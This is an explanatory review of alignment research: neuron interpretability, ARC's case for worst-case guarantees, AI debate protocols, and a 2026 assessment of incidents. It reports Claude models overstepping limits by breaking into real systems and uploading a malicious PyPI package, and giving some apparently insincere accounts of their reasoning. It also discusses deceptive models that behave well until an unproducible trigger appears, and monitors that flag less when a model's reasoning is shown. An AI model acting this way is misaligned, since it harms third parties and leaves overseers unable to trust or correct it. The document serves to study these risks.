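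### Readable neurons in large models

Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, have found that large language models look more orderly than many of them feared. The common view was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is called superposition. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

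Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the packing is mostly an illusion. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

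Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed by association. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that short descriptions can predict when neurons will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for two unrelated things named John, a password-cracking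 program and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases.

This is evidence that ordinary training doesn't scramble networks the way an obfuscator would. It also suggests that trained networks contain plenty of structure for advice to describe. But describing what each neuron does is still far from explaining what the whole network does.

The connections between a model's components can be misleading even when the components themselves are readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that link readable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Two components that never act together on real text can still have a strong connection, which someone reading the weights would mistake for part of the mechanism. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap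 usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

Rare behavior is a bigger gap. In Hilton's example, a model misbehaves when three neurons all indicate that the year is 2032. Knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to work out how often all three fire together, which is what ARC wants to estimate. The AlgZoo model shows the same problem on a small scale. ARC can explain what five of its units do but still can't estimate the model's accuracy competitively.

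Averages over neurons or ordinary text can also hide exceptions. In a model with a million neurons, 2% is 20,000 neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, reports that discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But a behavior that appears once in a billion prompts could depend entirely on the discarded activations, and removing it would hardly affect the loss. According to the same post, interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate problematic behavior in situations nobody had foreseen.

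Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of full understanding. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior they don't put into words. ARC is pursuing the more ambitious goal of full understanding, with fewer supporting results on trained models.

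### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's bets

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), David Matolcsi doubted that every regularity has an explanation, asked how anyone would choose which regularities to explain, and worried that an explanation might leave out scheming. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that the critique predates much of what ARC now considers central.

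On brute facts, Christiano argues that surprising results of computations have nearly always turned out to have reasons. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search method expected to succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, researchers eventually find out why. He sees a trained network as more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

He answers that the explanation never has to label scheming. For example, a chess program might deliberately play badly in certain games. Trying is part of how the program wins, so an estimate based on the full mechanism should give it a lower chance of winning those games, even though ARC's estimator would never report that the program isn't trying. Similarly, a developer could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a model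 starts trying to take over.

This wouldn't work if the model could hide its takeover from any investigation. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment, but he admits this is far from foolproof.

These answers make the goal both clearer and more demanding. Matolcsi asked how anyone would choose what to explain, and Christiano replied that the explanation should cover everything the model learned. ARC can't yet do that for a model with 432 parameters. One reader of *Returning to ARC* suggested chess programs as an intermediate case, and another asked whether it would help to explain only the neural network that evaluates positions. Christiano replied that the first step would be to estimate White's chance of winning a position under random play more accurately than one can by playing out random games.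 The next would be to explain why the network's evaluations predict the winner. He thinks success would be perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model.

Christiano gives less than even odds to the riskier of his two bets, which is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena, and he hopes a similar search could find their explanations.

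The AlgZoo failure is some evidence against the second bet, because gradient descent found a 432-parameter model that ARC has not managed to explain despite years of work on explanations. The evidence is indirect, since ARC's researchers analyzed the finished weights largely by hand, while the bet is about an automatic search, which ARC doesn't yet know how to set up.

Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

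## The case for worst-case guarantees

ARC cannot yet explain a model with 432 parameters, so anyone who wants guarantees without exceptions needs a strong reason for such an ambitious goal. The usual reason is that rare failures become more common when something searches for them. Which guarantee would help depends on who or what is searching and what they can choose.

### Three adversaries

A hostile user can keep sending prompts to a network with fixed weights until one works, so protection requires a claim about every input to that one network. A malicious developer chooses the weights and might plant a backdoor before anyone else sees the network. Protecting against this requires a method that works on every network the developer could build.

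The third adversary is the model itself. Training sets its weights and people supply its inputs, but a deceptive model can behave well until it encounters a situation that its testers never created. The claim therefore has to cover every input, but only for networks that training might produce. ARC worries mostly about this adversary, although the matching sampling principle (MSP) for all networks better fits the case of a malicious developer.

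Hostile users can already make ordinary trained networks fail. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that carefully chosen inputs defeat even game-playing systems that normally play far better than any human. It warns that performance against an adversary may keep lagging behind average performance. Wolf, Wies and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect language models to be vulnerable too. Within their framework, if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, there are prompts that trigger it, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. The theorem doesn't establish how hard those prompts are to find.

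At a large enough scale, rare failures happen even without an adversary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A failure rate of one in 100 million would mean at least ten failures daily. Because models choose their words partly at random, a prompt that got a harmless answer in testing can occasionally get a harmful one later.

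### The argument from deception

The argument about the model itself has three premises:

1. The model can find some difference between testing and deployment.
2. It behaves well whenever it might be in a test.
3. It would behave badly in some situation outside tests.

If all three are true, good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in the situations that matter. Suppose a trustworthy model and a deceptive one would each pass a certain test 99.9% of the time. Then passing the test, even a million times, doesn't change the odds that a model is trustworthy rather than deceptive.

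The first premise requires less than it may seem to, because the model doesn't have to recognize tests. It could treat everything as a test until it sees something that testers couldn't have faked. If it mistakes real use for a test, it only misses an opportunity to misbehave. The model in Hilton's example, which waits for convincing evidence that the year is 2032, works this way.

The second premise requires the model to have a reason to behave well. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a model that has worked out which behavior is rewarded in training could behave that way to keep gradient descent from changing its real goals. Christiano considers two kinds of model. One wants reward, so it avoids bad behavior that developers would catch and penalize, but if it became powerful enough, it could instead prevent them from catching that behavior. The other has long-term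 goals of its own and behaves well because it wants developers to deploy it widely. Its behavior already looks right, so further training might make it more capable without correcting its goals.

The third premise is the most uncertain, since training might rarely or never produce such a model. Shlegeris points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that a misaligned AI system works against its developers and will use any strategy they fail to block, but gradient descent isn't trying to hurt anyone. The importance of deceptive models that could pass every test therefore depends on how common they are among the models training might produce, not on whether any exist.

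However, a low rate of deception among training runs doesn't guarantee a low rate among released models. Developers discard models that fail their tests, which can make deception more common among those that remain. Suppose that out of 100 possible runs, 85 would produce models that misbehave openly, 10 would produce trustworthy models and 5 would produce deceptive ones. If the tests catch all the openly misbehaving models but none of the deceptive ones, a developer who retrains until a model passes will end up with a deceptive model a third of the time.

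### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes all N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/N.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. After a million such tests, the bound is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. These bounds also assume that the tests are independent, and 10,000 prompts built from the same few templates may provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate ones.

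More seriously, the bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the inputs that cause failures are 1,000 times as common after release, a million tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.3% instead of 0.0003%. If the tests could never have included those inputs, the tests put no bound on the failures they cause.

Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for inputs that make the model fail and training it not to fail on them. But the space of inputs is so large that the Alignment Research Center doubts anyone can search it thoroughly enough. Christiano once gave an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing would find only ten more. A widely used model encounters far more situations than its testers can create, so it would fail in some that they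 never found.

### A trigger nobody can produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until it sees those two primes. Checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication, so the model can easily recognize the right answer. But even testers who understood the model perfectly couldn't make it misbehave, because they couldn't produce the input. Guessing a prime of the right length would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁵ attempts. If someone factored the number and published the result, every copy of the model might see it and misbehave.

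This case is also hard for ARC's plan to estimate the probability of catastrophes. On any distribution that testers could write down and sample from, the true probability is astronomically small. Matolcsi argues that training the model to lower such a tiny probability would hardly change the model. ARC acknowledges the problem and thinks the worst case will need a more sophisticated version of the plan.

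Hilton suggests that testers might describe a distribution they cannot sample from. For example, they could ask how the model behaves on inputs that contain a correct factorization, and an estimator might derive the answer from the model's internal logic. Christiano earlier made a similar proposal, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops, in which an adversary describes a bad input instead of producing it. However, a description may match no possible input, so developers could penalize a model for something that can never happen. The model might also contain the condition in obfuscated form, and then nobody would know what to describe.

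Christiano argues that the condition should leave a trace. A model needs its intelligence to do serious deliberate harm, and gradient descent develops only the machinery that the model uses in training. The harmful plan should therefore depend on machinery that also runs on training data, so in some sense the model is already checking for its trigger there and not finding it. Someone who could read the mechanism could then remove it without seeing the trigger. Christiano warned that the argument is very subtle, and it doesn't provide a way to find the check among billions of weights.

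The RSA-2048 model is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that training has produced one. It is still a counterexample to the idea that enough testing would expose any deceptive model.

### Rejecting methods on paper

Even someone who doubts that deceptive models are likely might have practical reasons to study the worst case. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a method for aligning AI and thinking of a plausible story in which the method fails badly. If he finds such a story, he rejects the method.

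One method Christiano rejected has an AI system predict what its cameras would show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. In his story of how this could fail, the system understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras. The predicted video looks better than anything that could really happen, so the plan gets the highest rating. Christiano didn't know when this would happen, if ever, but the fact that nothing he knew ruled it out was enough for him to reject the method.

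Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than predicting what it will do in practice, so research can move faster. Researchers can work with simple, extreme examples, and a method that survives them might still work if AI develops in unexpected ways. In 2021 Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't come up with a plausible story of failure. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break it, rather than on a proof.

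The stories themselves can also fail. In one, an AI system simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on, which is impossible. Christiano dropped that version but found that a system with a less detailed model of the world led to much the same problem.

Critics object that real neural networks don't learn anything as simple as the reasoning in these stories. Christiano replies that complicated networks will probably still contain steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modeling. He also knew of no alignment method that worked *because* a network was complicated. This answer is reasonable for methods that must work on every part of a network, but weaker for methods that exploit regularities in trained weights, which a made-up example may not have.

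The Alignment Research Center accepts missing such methods as a drawback of its approach. Applied strictly, the rule would have excluded the simplex method in 1972, when Klee and Minty published their cubes. Christiano could answer that nobody was likely to submit such a problem by accident, so the failure wasn't plausible. Whether the rule excludes a method therefore depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and he concedes that the term is imprecise.

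Shlegeris lists other reasons for worst-case thinking that don't require an adversary:

- Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier situations.
- Extra effort may matter most where success and failure are equally likely. If progress moves the odds along an S-shaped curve, the same amount of progress changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for situations somewhat worse than they expect, while those who think it is likely should do the opposite.
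- Many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect terrorists to infiltrate the team that labels training data, but thinks there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one.

He also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's point that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

The first two reasons are for choosing what to work on and don't bear on how likely disaster is. A researcher could accept both while believing that typical trained models are harmless. But the cryptographers' reason no longer applies if the pessimistic assumption makes the problem unsolvable. ARC's own impossibility result for circuits is an example, and ARC responded by assuming that the defender can also watch the training.

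### Deception and recklessness in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each case, the model's task was to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

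In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation.

Anthropic tested how far that statement explained the behavior. Separate copies of the model looked at each piece of evidence by itself and judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had made this judgment in its reasoning about 1% of the time. The researchers then went back to the moment before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside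 the exercise stayed near 45%. When they added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that a company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a note from the operator that the attack was unauthorized stopped it completely. An internal research model first concluded that it had found a replica of the entire internet, then realized its error and stopped. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly tried to abandon the task before it attacked other systems.

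Anthropic calls these failures recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task. The argument from deception requires a model that behaves well in tests so that it can act differently later, and none of the four models did this.

There are weak signs that some of what Mythos 5 said was insincere. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. When it had conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession 56% of the time. Anthropic concluded that some of these contradictory answers could not be honest reports of the model's beliefs. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internals also gave weak evidence of a mismatch between its answers and its beliefs. Still, making excuses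 to finish a task is quite different from waiting for a chance to escape control.

The findings on test awareness are mixed. Models clearly reason about whether they are being tested, and Christiano considers current systems fully aware of being evaluated. But they can be badly wrong. In one of Anthropic's later simulations, a model took a date in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, because it assumed the year was 2025. Hilton's deceptive model would have to be much better at recognizing when it is being tested.

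Under the second premise, a deceptive model behaves best when it suspects a test, but these models behaved worse when they called their surroundings simulated. In simulated versions of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and in every such run they had said that the situation was fake. Such tests may therefore exaggerate how much harm a model would do when it knows the situation is real. Anthropic suspects that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That assumption would make them dangerous in real situations that resemble tests.

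The incidents do support the point about untested distributions. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't warned of anything this severe, and they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Once Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, so a handful of runs would have exposed the problem. More samples from the old scenarios wouldn't have helped. An estimator for rare events would also have needed the right scenario, which is why ARC's plan includes a search for distributions on which the model behaves badly.

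The case also shows that an overseer can be misled even when there is no proof that the model meant to deceive it. An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

A separate incident is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The September assessment doesn't cover this incident, so its finding that the models concealed nothing doesn't apply here.

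### Limits on the adversary

The argument from deception doesn't justify a claim about all networks, because a deceptive model comes from a training run with limited computing power and has to make its decisions with limited computation when it runs. The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" version of the MSP already allows for limits on training.

A model's limited computing power doesn't make testing it reliable, though. The RSA-2048 model can check for its trigger with one multiplication, yet nobody can produce that trigger. Critics can fairly ask ARC to consider fewer networks, but narrowing the set of networks doesn't justify ignoring inputs that are hard to find.

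Cryptographers made much of their progress by proving guarantees under stated assumptions, which suggests that guarantees can be useful even when they are conditional. Nobody has proved that RSA encryption is unbreakable, and security engineers improve their defenses step by step without perfect guarantees.

Another objection is that existing methods may be good enough. They performed better in the experiments Hilton describes, which covered the narrow problem of estimating the probability of rare outputs. He and Gabriel Wu used transformers with one to four layers and tried to estimate the probability that a particular word would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model.

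The best method that used the model's internals split the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so n runs gave n² artificial examples. The other methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts for a thousandth as much. Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling performed better of the two. However, it relied on gradients to find inputs likely to produce the rare output, and gradients would be little help in finding the factors of RSA-2048.

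Ordinary training can also reduce recklessness. For Mythos 5, Anthropic removed some training tasks that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the specific failures in these incidents. The scores come from simulated tests, so they are good evidence about reckless models but would be poor evidence about a deceptive one.

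Christiano himself expects existing methods to keep working. In 2026 he put the chance that current methods for alignment and control "break down before we reach broadly superhuman AI" at 20–30%. He means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He denies that today's models are aligned, and he doesn't think the other 70–80% of cases are safe, because developers might apply workable methods badly. His overall probability of an AI takeover is similar, but he calls that partly a coincidence. Even if existing methods did break down, people might find new ones or agree not to build systems they couldn't control.

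One critic thought Christiano was far too optimistic about existing alignment methods, among which he counts adding training environments loosely associated with good behavior. The critic believed that most alignment work consists of adding such environments, and that no technique now in use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems.

He sees ARC's work as a backup for the 20–30%. He expects that if existing methods failed, people would have months or years, not decades, to find a replacement, and emergencies would take up much of their attention. So he wants some of the thinking done beforehand. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could cut the risk of takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks very few other projects offer as large a reduction.

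## The same dispute over AI debate as a method of oversight

Researchers also disagree about worst-case guarantees in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner. Theorists have proved that an honest debater can win under certain conditions. They have revised those conditions since 2018, because the first theorem required debaters with unlimited computing power.

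### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. One AI system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and another, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of weighing everything for and against both places. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether that is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

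Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. It shows that for every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because debates have the same form as a standard description of PSPACE. The answer is "yes" exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. If the debate were a single statement from Alice, the judge could handle only the problems in NP.

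Counting primes is an example of how much this demands of the debaters. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 bits. Alice says how many of them are prime and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge does very little work, but in every round Bob has to know which count is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 10¹⁵ steps for 100-bit numbers and more than 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000-bit numbers.

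The theorem holds for every question and every opponent, but only if the honest debater can do computations that no real system could. Irving and colleagues called the connection to complexity theory an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### An error that nobody can find

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can make an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions. It is a different problem from obfuscated networks.

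In Barnes's example, Alice claims that RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, is itself prime. Its smaller factor must be below its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁸. Alice splits the numbers from 2 up to that point into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob may challenge any one claim, and Alice then splits that range into ten again. A fast test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so both debaters know that one claim is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number. If Bob guesses in every round, his chance of reaching the factor is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

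In this case the judge could run the fast test and ignore the debate. On a question with no such test, the judge would have only the argument, and an honest argument could look exactly like a dishonest one. If the number were prime, Alice could truthfully make the same ten claims, and Bob would again fail to show an error. A judge who accepts every unrefuted argument will therefore accept some false ones, but distrusting long arguments will mean rejecting some that are true.

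### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. Bob can then check every step with about as much computation as Alice used, and point to any wrong step. The judge checks only the step Bob points to. Alice can't write out the whole argument for RSA-2048, because there are far too many numbers to rule out one by one.

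The theorems treat human judgment as a black box that both the debaters and the judge can consult. They cover every task that takes a polynomial number of steps, where a step may be a human judgment. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which for a million steps is about 20 times the length of the task, ignoring constant factors. The honest debater wins on every question against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is.

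People often disagree, so another theorem allows the judgments to be random. Suppose Alice, reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaves out one study as flawed. Alice has to predict what share of people would call it flawed, say three quarters. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge checks it against a sample of people's opinions. With random judgments, the protocol guarantees the right verdict in only 60% of debates, but the majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

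This theorem needs the extra assumption that if every judgment's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgments grows with K². Even with K = 1, the protocol as published takes about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, although the version checked in Lean has different constants. K can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million-step task. The final answer therefore must not be too sensitive to small errors in the individual judgments.

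The main limitation is that the argument must be one that people could have checked in full by reading it. A very capable system might reach correct conclusions that have no such argument, or whose argument is too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any protocol could handle those cases and still give the honest debater an efficient strategy. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that use a single prover instead of two debaters, for computations that consult a black box.

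### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that nobody writes out in full, and give the debaters different jobs. Bob, the estimator, starts by giving a probability that the original claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, predicts whether Bob's existing probability for the current claim will prove too high, too low or about right.
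2. Alice breaks the claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for which of them are true.
4. Alice earns a reward if the new probabilities show an error in the direction Alice predicted.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob can now do well in the RSA-2048 debate without finding the factor. Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that each has a 10% chance of containing it. These probabilities are consistent with the number not being prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick a range for which Bob's estimate is badly off.

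The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is "stable", a condition explained below. Second, even without these conditions, for every Alice there is an honest Bob that keeps Alice's average reward roughly proportional to how often Alice's answers are correct. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only up to a known multiple.

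The guarantee for Bob is weaker than the one from 2023, in which a single honest strategy beats every opponent, because each Alice may require a different Bob. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers at each step. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists but leaves finding it to training. ARC's matching sampling principle for all networks likewise leaves open how to find the advice.

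| | Original debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | All of PSPACE | Those with an argument short enough to write out and check | Those with checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers, plus a stable breakdown that Alice can answer |
| Opponents | All | All, even with unlimited computing power | All for an honest Alice; one particular Alice for an honest Bob |
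| Guarantee holds | On every question | On every question | On average over questions |
| Honest side's computation | Unlimited | Slightly more than the task itself | For Bob, a bounded multiple of Alice's |
| Judge | A polynomial-time algorithm | A constant number of human judgments | One human judgment per debate |

### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, at every stage of the breakdown, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the wrong answers are correlated.

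Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, an opponent has to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies. If the opponent picks that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being discredited and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study can therefore create at most a 4% doubt about the majority.

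By contrast, an argument might have 100 steps that all have to be correct. Bob could say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step is then 99% likely to be correct, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. This is the worst possible value because ρ never exceeds the number of subclaims. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 has the same form, and the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this form from false ones.

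A question may have both stable and unstable arguments. To show that a number is prime, an honest Alice could instead argue that it passes most of 30 runs of a randomized primality test. A prime passes every run, while a composite number passes each one at most a quarter of the time. An opponent would have to discredit about half of the runs to change the conclusion, so ρ is about 2 as long as the judge can check each run directly. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should favor it because unstable ones lose on average.

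However, Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims. Without that condition, stability would be too easy to achieve, because algebraic encodings can add so much redundancy to an argument that no small set of subclaims matters. But Alice might then have no idea whether the subclaims were true.

Stability was the hardest part of the theory to define correctly. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem false. Three of the current authors found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

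### Do real questions have stable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption natural for empirical science and legal arguments, which often combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. Mathematical proofs are the obvious exception, because one wrong step invalidates them. The paper suggests that debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest.

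But many safety questions have the same form as a proof. The direct argument that a program never does anything catastrophic is as unstable as possible, because it requires every part of the program's behavior to be harmless. An argument that the program behaves well on most inputs is stable, because it can rest on a majority of tests. Contracts and laws motivated the 2023 paper. A single misplaced comma in one has cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and the direct argument that a contract contains no such comma is also unstable.

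For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice provide many tests, so that Bob can doubt any one of them and still accept the conclusion. The tests are reasonable evidence about ordinary bugs, but a program with a backdoor can pass all of them, just as a deceptive model can have a clean test record. The tests therefore provide a stable argument about the program's typical behavior, but the only argument for the worst-case claim is unstable.

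The theorem still applies to a fully unstable argument if the designers set ρ equal to the number of subclaims at each split, but debate then saves very little work. For example, an argument with five levels and 12 subclaims at each split has about 250,000 steps at the bottom. The theorem suggests that training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal if ρ is 4, but about 250,000 if ρ is 12, which is as many debates as there are steps.

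Critics of worst-case research might still like how the protocol divides the risk. A dishonest Alice gains nothing on average by making an unstable argument, because Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If real questions turn out to lack stable arguments, debate will be less useful because honest systems will fail to convince the judge of true claims. Developers would notice this failure because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

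### Right on average

The guarantee for Bob holds on average over a distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't prove that the judge can always tell which debater is correct. They believe an average-case analysis is necessary here but haven't proved it.

A second theorem bounds how often Alice is right after successful training. If Alice commits to a strategy, Bob adapts to it, and neither can gain much by changing, then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε = 0.01. This result is about typical questions, but it assumes that Alice has a stable argument and correct answers to the subclaims on almost every question. In the example with five levels and ρ = 4, she must have both on all but about 2.4 questions in a million.

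Another difficulty is how much computation Bob may need. The theorem's limit on Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. For the same example, the limit is more than 10²⁴ gates for each bit of the question, and each gate may query Alice. This is only an upper limit, and a trained network might estimate the probabilities well with a tiny fraction of that many gates. The theorem doesn't cover whether ordinary training would produce such a network.

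An average guarantee also does little to rule out rare lies. If Alice answered one question in a million dishonestly, the average reward would hardly change. Lowering ε from 0.01 to one in a million would limit such answers to a few in a million, but it would multiply the limit on Bob's size by 100 million. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the training distribution. Debate can therefore give a good training signal and still fail to detect a deceptive model.

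### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organization that works on aligning superintelligent AI. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about AI alignment, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Each began by stating beliefs he suspected the other would reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment" to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), and Irving signaled strong disagreement. Of the topics they went on to discuss, they covered scalable oversight in the most depth.

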